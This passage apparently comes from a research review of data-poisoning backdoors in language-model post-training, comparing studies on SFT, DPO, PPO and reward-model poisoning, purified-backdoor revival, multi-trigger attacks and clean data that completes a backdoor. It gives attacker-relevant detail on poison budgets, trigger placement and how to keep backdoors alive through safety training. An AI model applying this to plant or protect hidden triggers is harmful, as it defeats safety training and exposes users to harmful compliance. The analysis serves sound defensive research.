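*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024) is the first detailed test of such an attack on PPO. Its attacker is an annotator who adds a trigger to prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful responses from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the attack needed about 5% to survive both reward modelling and PPO in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That would be 7,500 of the 150,000 pairs in the imaginary model's preference data, which is a lot for one annotator.

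Zhang, Sun and colleagues included a released 7-billion-parameter model from this work in their tests. Its ASR was only 26.9%, but none of four defences lowered it, and it rose to 38.9% after one of them, so even a weak backdoor can be hard to remove. A detector that examines prompts while the model is in use flagged the triggered prompts on only one of two test sets.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found DPO more vulnerable than PPO. They could plant a backdoor in 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data, but estimated that PPO required 4% or more. Part of the difference comes from a more capable attacker, who picked the pairs with the greatest influence on the DPO update. A dataset's publisher could do that, but someone who labels whatever pairs arrive could not. In the imaginary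 model, the publisher would need to poison 750 pairs.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on two kinds of attack through preference data. One inserted mentions of a chosen person, company or topic into answers, and the other made answers worse in some respect, such as honesty, when a trigger was present. Larger models were not inherently more resistant. The effect grew log-linearly with the poison rate, without the threshold seen in SilentCall. If that holds for other preference attacks, even a little extra poison in a later stage would have some effect, while in fine-tuning it might have almost none until the total reached some critical number.

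### Learned preferences that rarely become behaviour

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* includes a DPO experiment that complicates the view of DPO as the easy target. The researchers trained two public SFT models, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using adapters, for one pass over preference pairs from HH-RLHF, 10% of which were poisoned. Each poisoned pair had a prompt about AI. The response labelled better expressed an unsolicited negative view of AI, while the other gave similar information without the opinion.

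| Measure | Pythia before | Pythia after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model gives the attacker's response the higher probability | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| ASR on new prompts about AI | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned preferences almost perfectly, but their outputs seldom reflected them. The researchers suggest that this happens because DPO focuses on relative preference. Its loss can fall even when the attacker's response becomes less likely. For example, if the log probability of that response falls from −100 to −105 while that of the other falls from −98 to −130, the model strongly prefers the attacker's response but is less likely to write it than before. SFT cannot lower its loss this way, because it directly raises the probability of the response it is given.

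Another possible explanation is that the models memorized the training pairs. The preference figures come from those pairs, while the attack success rate comes from new prompts. Measuring preferences on new pairs would distinguish the two explanations. If the models still preferred the attacker's response, the problem would be in turning preferences into generated text; otherwise, it would be in generalizing beyond the training pairs.

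The same topic worked almost perfectly as a trigger when the researchers used SFT, but the comparison is limited because the SFT model had to output a one-word label, while the DPO model had to volunteer an opinion in a longer answer. The choice of behaviour may also explain part of the conflict with the results of Pathmanathan and colleagues. Their attack asked for compliance with harmful requests, and a language model can usually write a compliant answer once something stops it from refusing. These models almost never expressed unprompted hostility to AI beforehand, so DPO had to make a rare response common by ranking alone. Preference poisoning might work much better on a model that earlier poisoning had already taught to write such responses.

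## Experiments that poison both fine-tuning and preference data

An attacker with access to both kinds of post-training data could use poisoned SFT data to teach the model an unwanted response, then use poisoned preference data to keep later safety training from removing that response. Sanderson and colleagues tried this in 2026. Their experiment is the closest published test of joint poisoning because it covered all four conditions such a test needs on the same models: no poison, each poison alone, and both together.

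### Models, data and the measure of success

The experiments used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Each model first went through SFT on 24,500 examples, including the 4,500 that teach it to refuse harmful requests. Preference learning then used pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The three pipelines were SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by PPO, and SFT followed by DPO and then PPO, with one pass over the data at each stage.

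The attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger, an ordinary English sentence, appears at the end of the prompt. A poisoned SFT example adds this sentence to a harmful request and replaces the refusal with a harmful answer. A poisoned preference pair adds the sentence to the prompt and swaps the labels of the two responses. The PPO experiments used the same poisoned data to train the reward model and to supply the prompts, which guaranteed that the trigger would appear during reinforcement learning, something a real attacker could not count on.

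A poisoned SFT example teaches the model more than a poisoned preference pair does, because it contains a complete harmful answer, while a swapped pair contains whatever two responses were already in the dataset. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues print, both responses are mild remarks about why people decline a vaccine, so swapping their labels teaches the model very little about complying with harmful requests.

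To measure the ASR, the team read the responses to 250 held-out harmful requests by hand and counted those that agreed to the request. Refusals and nonsense counted as failed attacks. This standard is lenient, since one response they marked as compliant only offers to help and contains nothing harmful. They therefore also scored responses with a reward model trained on clean data, which gives lower scores to more harmful answers. People may disagree about borderline responses, but that could hardly change an ASR from 0% to 100%.

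### Fine-tuning poison followed by DPO

SFT with 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 90%, but DPO on clean data then brought it to near zero in all four models. The backdoor survived when some of the preference data was also poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues then asked how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of poison, 1.5% in total. On Qwen3 1.7B, the best of the three options was 0.5% in the SFT data and 1% in the preference data. They call this pattern "additive".

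The same total rate can mean different amounts of poison, however, because the SFT rate is a share of the refusal examples only. An SFT rate of 0.5% is about 22 examples. Sanderson and colleagues do not give the size of their preference set, but Pathmanathan and colleagues counted 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and Rando and Tramèr's counts for the same data agree. On that basis, 0.5% of the preference data is about 212 pairs. The table shows the main results for Qwen3 1.7B, with both rates converted into counts and rounded down.

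| SFT poison | DPO poison | Poisoned SFT examples | Poisoned pairs | Total | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0 | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 0 | 638 | 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 0 | 850 | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 22 | 425 | 447 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 90 | 212 | 302 | 60.8% |

The preference counts may be too low. Sanderson and colleagues show PPO results after 7,500 training steps, which would take 120,000 prompts with their stated batch size of 16 and a single pass. Either the preference set was much larger than 42,537 pairs or each step covered fewer than 16 prompts. A larger set would raise every number in the column of poisoned pairs and leave the SFT column unchanged.

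The conversion makes the main comparison more favourable to splitting. The split attack replaced 213 of the poisoned preference pairs with 22 poisoned SFT examples, which reduced the total from 638 poisoned items to 447, and it still had a higher ASR than DPO poison alone.

Measuring budgets in percentages rather than counts weakens two other comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues point out that 2% SFT poison with 0.5% DPO poison reached only 60.8% despite a "greater total budget" of 2.5%. In counts, that budget was a third smaller than the one that reached 100%, so the lower ASR is expected and does not show that the attacker divided the poison badly. The comparison with SFT poison alone is uneven because they tested at most 180 poisoned SFT examples, whereas a budget of 447 would have made up about 10% of the refusal data. More SFT poison would probably not have helped, since the model had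 already learned the backdoor from 90 examples and lost it during clean DPO, but no one has tested this.

In pre-training, the number of poisoned examples seems to be a better measure than their rate, as Anthropic and its partners found, but this may not hold for preference data. Rando and Tramèr found weak evidence of the opposite in PPO. Two passes over data with 3% poison exposed the model to the trigger more often than one pass over data with 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. They concluded that the rate probably matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. However, their test doesn't separate the effects of rate and number very well, because repeating the same prompts is not the same as adding new ones.

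### How far to trust a single grid

Sanderson and colleagues give one result for each combination of poison rates and don't report how results vary across random seeds. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of 250 prompts, which is too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts. It could easily come from the training run, since results varied widely between seeds in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Pallakonda and colleagues.

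The team chose an SFT rate of 0.5% for its DPO experiments because it was the lowest rate in the grid that reached almost 100% with no more than 1% DPO poison. Because this combination was selected for doing well, part of its lead over the alternatives may also be luck. Repeating only three conditions (1% DPO poison alone, 1.5% alone, and the split) with five seeds each would resolve most of this uncertainty, and would take little compute on a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

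The speed of learning provides some independent support. The ASR rose faster during DPO with the split budget than with 1.5% DPO poison alone, even though the split budget put a third fewer poisoned pairs in the DPO data. Chance variation at the final checkpoint would not explain the faster rise, although chance variation between runs still could.

### Whether "additive" is the right word

One way to test whether the poisons' effects are additive is to compare the pair's ASR with the sum of the separate ASRs. SFT poison alone had an ASR of 0% after DPO, so the sum is the ASR of 1% DPO poison alone. Sanderson and colleagues report that DPO poison alone reached 92.8% at a rate of 1.5% and 100% only at 2%. If the ASR rises with the poison rate, 1% DPO poison alone reached at most 92.8%. The pair's ASR therefore exceeded the sum by at least 7 points, and possibly by much more, so by this test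 the poisons reinforced each other.

Another possibility is that the doses add up, with each percentage point of SFT poison worth some fixed amount of DPO poison. Let that amount be c, so that the effective dose is

d = (DPO rate) + c × (SFT rate)

and suppose that a higher effective dose never gives a lower ASR. The split attack did better than 1.5% DPO poison alone, which requires 1 + 0.5c to be greater than 1.5, so c must be greater than 1. But then 4% SFT poison alone has an effective dose above 4%, and it should do at least as well as the 2% of DPO poison that reached 100%. Its actual ASR was 0%. The combination of 2% and 0.5% would have an effective dose above 2.5% and should also have reached 100%, but it reached 60.8%. No value of c fits, and this holds whatever the size of the preference set, because the calculation uses only rates.

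SFT poison seems to make each poisoned preference pair more effective, but to contribute nothing to the finished model when there are no poisoned pairs. It therefore does not work as a substitute for preference poison. "Additive" is a reasonable label for the budget comparison Sanderson and colleagues made, but readers who take the word in its ordinary sense will expect the wrong result in most of the grid.

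They also describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack seems negligible when tested alone. That fits SFT poison, which clean DPO made invisible. It fits DPO poison much less well, because a developer who measured an ASR of 92.8% in a model with 1.5% DPO poison would not think the threat negligible. The danger they have demonstrated for DPO is narrower. A developer might judge a low rate of preference poison to be tolerable without knowing that the SFT data had lowered the amount needed.

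Adding 22 poisoned SFT examples halved the rate of DPO poison needed to reach 100%, from 2% to 1%. The attacker still needs about 425 poisoned pairs, which is more than an annotator who labels a few dozen could supply. The reduction might also be different under another training recipe. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen pairs for Llama 2 7B, poisoning 1% of the data had almost no effect. After five passes, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's responses at an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, about the same as with 0.1% poison. At 4%, the average rose to 3.4. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained small adapters, while Sanderson and colleagues updated all of the model's weights during DPO. If the amount of preference poison needed without SFT poison varies this much, the reduction from adding SFT poison probably varies too.

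### Protecting a backdoor or reviving one

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor but does not eliminate it. The runs with both poisons do not establish this, because their preference data contained poison from the start of DPO, when the SFT backdoor was still fully active. The poisoned pairs may have just kept it from fading. The clean-DPO runs show that the backdoor stops working without poisoned pairs, but nobody then trained those models on poisoned data to see whether it came back quickly.

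If late poison can revive a dormant backdoor as well as protect an active one, an attacker who poisoned the pre-training data could add it after several clean stages. Otherwise, it has to arrive before clean training makes the backdoor dormant. In this study, only the three-stage pipeline provides evidence on a second poison that arrives after a clean stage.

### Fine-tuning poison followed by PPO

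With PPO, neither poison worked alone. The effect of poisoning 2% of the SFT data disappeared when the reward model was clean. When the SFT data was clean, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data, about 2,100 pairs, produced an ASR near zero. With both poisons, the ASR rose sharply in the larger models, a result the paper calls "complementary". Poisoning only the reward model's data probably failed because a model trained on clean refusals hardly ever produces a harmful answer for PPO to reward.

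In Llama, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data, again about 22 examples, was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful when 5% of the reward model's training data was poisoned. More SFT poison made the answers more harmful still, even where the ASR hardly changed. The ASR doesn't reflect this increase because a vague agreement and a detailed harmful answer count equally toward it.

Qwen3 1.7B resisted the attack entirely. Even with 2% SFT poison and 10% reward-model poison, its triggered and untriggered responses received nearly identical scores. The team interprets this as evidence of a threshold in model capacity, which is plausible, but only one model fell below the supposed threshold. A caption in the paper also contradicts this result by attributing the full grid of PPO results to Qwen3 1.7B, although the grid shows the combined attack largely succeeding. The grid presumably comes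 from one of the larger models, most likely Llama, since the appendix shows Llama's scores over the same range of combinations.

Some of the contrast between PPO and DPO may come from the training settings. The team used adapters for PPO and full fine-tuning for DPO, and weighted the penalty for moving away from the reference model at 0.3 in PPO and 0.1 in DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison when this weight was lower. These differences do not affect the comparison within PPO, where every condition used the same settings, but they make it risky to conclude that PPO always requires poison at both stages. Poisoning the reward model alone might have worked with a second pass over the data, since Rando and Tramèr found that an attack with 3% poison failed after one pass of PPO but succeeded after two.

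### An earlier experiment with poison at both stages

Rando and Tramèr had already poisoned both stages. They first swapped the labels in HH-RLHF, then used the preferred responses from the altered dataset for SFT. The poisoned conversations therefore taught the model harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began. They also built their reward models from the resulting SFT models, so the poison in SFT could also affect the outcome through the reward models. In a footnote, they say they included the poison in SFT "out of simplicity".

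Their figure of about 5% for a successful attack on PPO therefore comes from poisoning both the SFT and the preference data, though readers usually take it as the amount of preference poison that PPO requires. They also ran SFT alone with 5% and 10% poison, and found no backdoor that carried over to new topics. With their clean models, these experiments cover three of the four conditions. For the fourth, preference poison with clean SFT data, they say only that the attack still works and give no figures.

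If Rando and Tramèr are right, their result conflicts with the finding by Sanderson and colleagues that 5% reward-model poison had no effect after clean SFT. Differences in the refusal data could explain the conflict. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of direct refusals before PPO, while Rando and Tramèr used only conversations from HH-RLHF, whose preferred responses are often evasive or confused instead of firm refusals. Rando and Tramèr's model may therefore have been more likely to give a harmful answer by chance, which PPO could then have reinforced. On this account, whether the two poisons are "complementary" depends on how thoroughly the clean SFT data has suppressed harmful answers. Publishing the missing condition from the older experiment would be a good first check.

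The two teams also got different results from poisoning only the SFT data. Rando and Tramèr used at least 2,100 poisoned conversations and got no general backdoor, whereas Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 to get one. The obvious difference is the quality of the poison. Responses that annotators ranked lower in HH-RLHF are often only slightly worse than the alternatives, but Sanderson and colleagues used answers that fully complied with explicit harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they contain.

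### A clean stage between two poisoned ones

In the three-stage pipeline, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the reward-model data in every run and varied which other data they poisoned. The results were similar on Llama and Qwen3 8B.

When they poisoned SFT and left DPO clean, the backdoor was largely gone before PPO began, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it. Poisoning both SFT and the reward model had worked in Llama when PPO followed SFT directly, but a clean DPO stage in between was enough to stop the attack. The team describes this stage as a filter. When they poisoned the DPO data instead of the SFT data, the backdoor lasted into PPO, and triggered responses still had clearly lower scores late in training. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack.

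This is weak evidence against the idea that the SFT backdoor was merely dormant after clean DPO. The poisoned reward model did not reactivate the backdoor, but reward-model poison has no effect on answers the model no longer gives. Poisoned SFT examples contain the harmful answer, so they would be much better suited to reactivating an old backdoor, and an attacker who could add them after DPO might succeed.

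The experiment lacks a run with poisoned DPO data followed by PPO with a clean reward model, so the results can't show whether the poisoned reward model helped the DPO backdoor survive. The team also judged these runs only by reward scores, which show that triggered answers became worse but not how many complied.

A clean stage would not always filter out the poison. The preference pairs here directly opposed the attacker's goal because they came from a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, whereas the mathematics pairs only slightly weakened the textbook backdoor of Chaudhari and colleagues.

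### Two attackers with different triggers

Sanderson and colleagues also considered attackers who work independently and choose different triggers. They poisoned 1% of Llama's SFT data with one trigger, then used another to poison 1% of its preference data for DPO or 3% for the reward model. They tested 100 prompts with each trigger alone and with both together.

| Pipeline | SFT trigger | Later trigger | Both triggers |
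|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | Mean score 0.44 | Mean score −5.23 | About the same as the DPO trigger alone |
| SFT, then PPO | No measurable change | Almost no change | The later poison dominates, according to the team |

Responses without a trigger had a mean score of 1.14 in the DPO pipeline, so the DPO trigger lowered the score by 6.37 points and the SFT trigger by 0.70. The team concludes that each trigger has an independent effect and that the later poison dominates when both appear. The DPO scores fit that conclusion, but preference training had already removed most of the SFT backdoor's effect, so the later poison had little to override. Both poisons also targeted the same behaviour. Testing which one prevails when they conflict would require poisons that target incompatible responses.

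The claim of two independent effects does not hold in the PPO pipeline, where the SFT trigger had no effect and the reward-model trigger had almost none. SFT poison and reward-model poison had produced a strong backdoor in Llama when they shared a trigger. This suggests that the SFT poison has to teach the model to respond to the same trigger that the reward model later favours, and that a general weakening of its refusals isn't enough. But the lower rate of reward-model poison may be part of the reason, since it was 3% here and 5% in the main PPO experiments. A run with separate triggers at 5% would show which explanation is right.

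The results are mildly reassuring about the risk from attackers who do not coordinate. Neither poison obviously strengthened the other's trigger, and in both pipelines the attacker who poisoned the earlier stage would have achieved less than they wanted.

### What carries over to pre-training poison

The most useful thing to carry over from Sanderson and colleagues is their design. They crossed several rates of early poison with several rates of late poison, which revealed an effect that testing each stage alone would have missed. Their results also show that the effects of poison in two training stages can reinforce each other in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and that early poison with no visible effect on the finished model on its own can still matter if there is late poison too.

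The effects are unlikely to be the same size when an attacker poisons both pre-training and post-training data. In this study, the second poisoned stage immediately followed the first in all but the three-stage runs. In those runs, a single clean stage in between was enough to stop the SFT and reward-model poison from working together. Pre-training poison has to last through the remaining clean pre-training text, and usually through mid-training, before the model reaches SFT. If the attacker then poisons only the preference data, the pre-training poison also has to last through clean SFT, which often includes many thousands of refusals.

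That comparison may understate the attacker's chances, because the kind of clean training matters as well as the amount. Web text and mid-training data contain few examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request, so each token may weaken a compliance backdoor much less than a token of harmlessness preference data does. An attacker who poisons pre-training therefore seems better off also poisoning SFT data than preference data. The SFT poison would come at the same time as the first concentrated safety training, as the DPO poison did here.

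The early poison may also differ in form. Sanderson and colleagues put both poisons in conversations, with the same trigger in the same position and the same target behaviour. Someone who poisons web text cannot be sure of matching the later format or of getting complete harmful answers past the filters. The jailbreak attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues failed, and may have left only a partly learned association with the trigger. The results of Sanderson and colleagues do not show whether such an association would make later poison more effective, as 22 complete SFT examples did.

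They also tested only one behaviour, which post-training strongly discourages. Late poison helped because it weakened this effect. If two poisons interacted for a behaviour that post-training does not target, such as producing gibberish, the cause would probably be different. For example, the late poison might teach the model to recognise an old trigger in a new conversation format.

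## Indirect experiments: re-poisoning, several triggers and altered pre-training data

Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training stopped their SFT backdoor from working, but they did not then add new SFT poison to see whether the backdoor would return. Other researchers have run that kind of test on image models. Some have put several poisons into one fine-tuning dataset, or changed a language model's pre-training data and then trained it further with a particular aim. These experiments answer parts of the question about joint poisoning, though mostly in models or settings unlike the imaginary assistant.

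### Re-poisoning image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether a backdoor is gone once a defence has brought its ASR close to zero. They used image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. They poisoned 2,500 of these (5%), and the trained networks put at least 96% of triggered test pictures in the attacker's class.

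Next they purified the networks, which means trying to remove a backdoor from a finished model, usually with a small amount of clean data. They used five published methods, which prune the network, train it further or reconstruct the trigger. All five brought the ASR below 6%. They then retrained each purified network for five passes over 1,000 pictures, including 1 to 10 poisoned ones that had the old trigger and were labelled with the attacker's class. They retrained a network previously trained only on clean pictures in the same way. The table shows the ASR before and after retraining, averaged over three runs, with ranges that cover the five purification methods.

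| Trigger | New poisoned pictures | Never poisoned, before | Never poisoned, after | Purified, before | Purified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 5 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8–4.2% | 100% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 1 | 0.9% | 8.1% | 0.0–5.8% | 55–100% |
| A different hidden pattern in each picture | 10 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.4–4.8% | 69–94% |
| Trigger added to correctly labelled pictures | 2 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.4–3.1% | 90–100% |

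These columns match the four conditions that a test of joint poisoning needs. With the checkerboard patch, neither poison alone produced an ASR above 5%, but the two together produced 100%. The attack clearly depended on both poisons, which shows that a backdoor can be dormant in the sense used here.

The ASR did not always recover so fully. In ResNet-50, a larger network, it recovered to only 18% to 24% in three combinations of trigger and purification method. In another test, with twice as much original poison, it recovered to 32% in one combination. All four figures were still well above those for the never-poisoned network.

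The never-poisoned control network did not go through purification, so the comparison does not rule out that purification itself makes a network quicker to learn any backdoor. This is unlikely, because Min and colleagues also purified networks by training them on pictures that contained the real trigger, paired with the correct labels. After the same retraining, the ASR of these networks was between 0.4% and 4.9%, about the same as for the never-poisoned one. So a dormant backdoor can be removed, but this method requires the defender to know the trigger. Ordinary post-training is more like the other five methods, since its data does not contain the trigger.

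### How much late poison the early poison saved

The contrast in the table is so sharp partly because the team chose amounts of new poison too small to significantly raise the ASR of the never-poisoned network. They explain that 10 pictures with the checkerboard patch, instead of 5, would have raised it significantly. This was a sensible choice for detecting a dormant backdoor, but it may make the advantage to an attacker look larger than it is. The 2,500 poisoned pictures in the original training might have reduced the number the second attacker needed by only a handful.

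To measure how much less new poison one network needs than the other, researchers would have to increase the amount step by step in both and compare the amounts at which each reached, say, 90%. Min and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Traces of the old backdoor

Min and colleagues suggest that the backdoor returns so easily because purification moves a network's weights only a short distance from the backdoored version. They mixed the weights of each purified network with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. The ASR of the ordinarily purified networks rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For networks purified with the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

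They tested the explanation with a new defence that deliberately pushes the weights further from the backdoored version, using reconstructed triggers in place of the real ones. With this defence, the average ASR after re-poisoning was 4.6% in the table's setting. This supports the explanation, though other effects of the defence may have contributed. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two percentage points.

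The team also revived the backdoor without retraining the purified network. They computed a faint pattern to add to each triggered picture, designed to imitate the effect of retraining, and it raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. The same patterns had almost no effect on never-poisoned networks, but this isn't independent evidence that the purified networks retained something of the backdoor, because the team had designed the patterns to fail on clean networks. The first version also fooled clean networks, so the team added a penalty for any pattern that worked on a network purified with the real trigger.

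### A model that describes pictures

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a re-poisoning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model closer to a chatbot, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text. They fine-tuned the part that connects its image encoder to its language model on 3,000 examples, about 300 of them poisoned, so that the model would produce a fixed phrase whenever a picture contained the trigger.

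The defence, OrthoPurify, compares the weight changes made by the suspect fine-tuning with those from a few steps of clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions of change agree, but a few are almost at right angles to anything in the clean version. OrthoPurify removes these. In the main experiments, this brought the ASR to 0% for six attacks on each of two models.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended models further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models treated with two older, pruning-based defences returned to a high ASR after as few as 50 examples, while the ASR of those treated with OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. They conclude that the older defences suppress the behaviour without removing its basis in the weights.

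Of the two older defences, only Fine-Pruning allows a real test for a dormant backdoor. It removes little-used neurons and then trains on clean data, and it had brought the ASR down to 0.6% and 3.7% on the two attacks used in the re-poisoning test. The other defence, which prunes parts of the network with unusually large weights, had left the ASR between 51% and 60% on the same attacks, so the backdoor was still active when the new poison was added.

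The comparison did not include a never-poisoned model. Fifty poisoned examples might have been enough to plant the backdoor in a clean copy of LLaVA, in which case the earlier poisoning did not help the attacker. The slower rise after OrthoPurify is evidence against this, but it could also mean that OrthoPurify makes a model harder to backdoor than a clean one. More helpfully, Yang and colleagues also calculated how much of the weight change along the backdoor's directions survived each defence. At least 93% remained after every older method, including Fine-Pruning, so a backdoor can apparently stop working while most of its trace in the weights remains.

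An attacker can also make a backdoor dormant on purpose. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in image encoders so that clean fine-tuning would activate them. However, their attacker controls how the encoder is trained as well as its data.

### From purification to post-training

These results give reason to expect that some language models with an ASR of zero after clean post-training still contain a dormant backdoor, but they do not show how common this is. The purification methods changed a trained network with little clean data and little computation, whereas a language model poisoned in pre-training may go through trillions of clean tokens and then millions of SFT examples. If distance from the backdoored weights protects a model, that much training might remove the trace that a short purification leaves behind. Min and colleagues leave language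 models to future work.

The late poison in both studies also paired the old trigger with the old output. Poisoned SFT examples would do the same, but a poisoned reward model would not. The image results therefore apply mainly to an attacker who can add SFT data and knows the old trigger. They provide little evidence about a second attacker who does not know about the first. Developers could also use re-poisoning to test for hidden backdoors if they had some idea of the trigger.

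### Several triggers in one dataset

Two independent attackers would probably choose different triggers. If a model had trouble learning several backdoors at once, their attacks would tend to interfere with each other. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found no sign of such interference among three triggers planted in a single fine-tuning run.

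They fine-tuned three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on ten tasks with about 500 examples each. The three triggers were two-word names, and the attacker wanted the model to mislabel any text that contained one. Each trigger had 150 poisoned examples, or 3% of the data. They trained some models with one trigger and others with all three. The table gives the ASR for each trigger when trained alone and when trained with the other two.

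| Trigger | Llama 3.2, 3B | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5%, 88.2% | 98.6%, 98.8% | 89.1%, 89.1% |
| Martin King | 90.1%, 90.2% | 95.9%, 96.5% | 90.9%, 92.3% |
| Paris France | 91.7%, 91.5% | 94.4%, 94.9% | 91.2%, 90.7% |

No figure changed by more than 1.5 points between training alone and training together. A name that was not a trigger produced the "wrong" label about 20% of the time, so the backdoors account for roughly 70 to 80 points of each rate. The small differences are probably not meaningful, since elsewhere in the paper the ASR of the Llama model trained only on "James Bond" is 86.8% instead of 89.5%, a gap of 2.7 points.

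The experiment is good at detecting interference but could hardly have detected reinforcement, because most of the rates were already near or above 90%. In a second set of runs, which left room for the rates to rise, the team tested prompts containing only one word of the trigger. They chose the additional triggers by how similar the Llama model's embeddings (numerical representations) of them were to its embedding of "James Bond".

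| Training | Full trigger | "James" only | "Bond" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 86.8% | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| With very similar triggers | 88.2% | 70.9% | 51.8% |
| With moderately similar triggers | 88.5% | 52.1% | 46.4% |
| With less similar triggers | 88.2% | 43.0% | 44.8% |

The partial triggers worked much better when the model had also learned similar ones. All three groups with added triggers contained more poison than the first, yet the least similar group showed almost no gain on "James". The extra poison alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, which seems to come from the similarity of the triggers.

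For joint poisoning, this suggests that a late trigger might benefit from an earlier one that merely resembles it. That would help an attacker whose original trigger reached the pre-training corpus in altered form. It would also make the backdoor easier to set off by accident, which increases the risk of discovery. But the experiment involved one attacker, one training stage and one kind of output, and no two triggers required incompatible behaviour. The model also learned all the triggers together, so no later training could weaken the first, unlike in the two-trigger experiment of Sanderson and colleagues.

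### Clean examples that complete a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the attack did not work without clean data, although discussions of joint poisoning usually assume that clean data does not help an attack. In other experiments, extra clean data weakened a backdoor, made no difference, or confined the behaviour more tightly to its trigger.

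Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't visibly contain it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael.

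When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Longer training did not cause this change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, gave at most 4%.

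Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings, three of which did not involve subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird's name with obsolete names from an 1838 book, and the unwanted trait was a tendency to answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed a model following a system prompt to game its grading criteria, and the trait was giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions under that prompt. The third used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

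| Setting | Trait with the trigger, poison only | Trait with the trigger, clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names, 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the grader, misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B. The third result is much weaker than the others. An untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time in that test, and the researchers report each run at its highest point during training, which makes a positive finding more likely. In that setting they also kept the total number of examples fixed by replacing poisoned examples with clean ones, instead of adding clean examples to the poisoned ones.

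### Why the clean examples help

In the poisoned number lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model cannot learn from these lists which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues propose that training mostly links the trait to the task, which takes up far more of the prompt than the name. An ordinary question that mentions Michael does not contain the task, so the trait stays hidden. From clean lists, the model can learn that the task alone does not trigger the trait, which leaves the name as the trigger.

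They express this with a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. Let q measure how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c. The share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is then

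L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to about 76%, but adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%, because q is zero. The number of poisoned examples also limits L. With only 500, L cannot exceed 25%, however much clean data there is.

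The experiments agree with the general pattern. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data, German answers fell back to 0%, and general instructions had no effect in the bird experiment either. Removing all the names from the training data also gave 0%. But a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which should not happen according to the formula.

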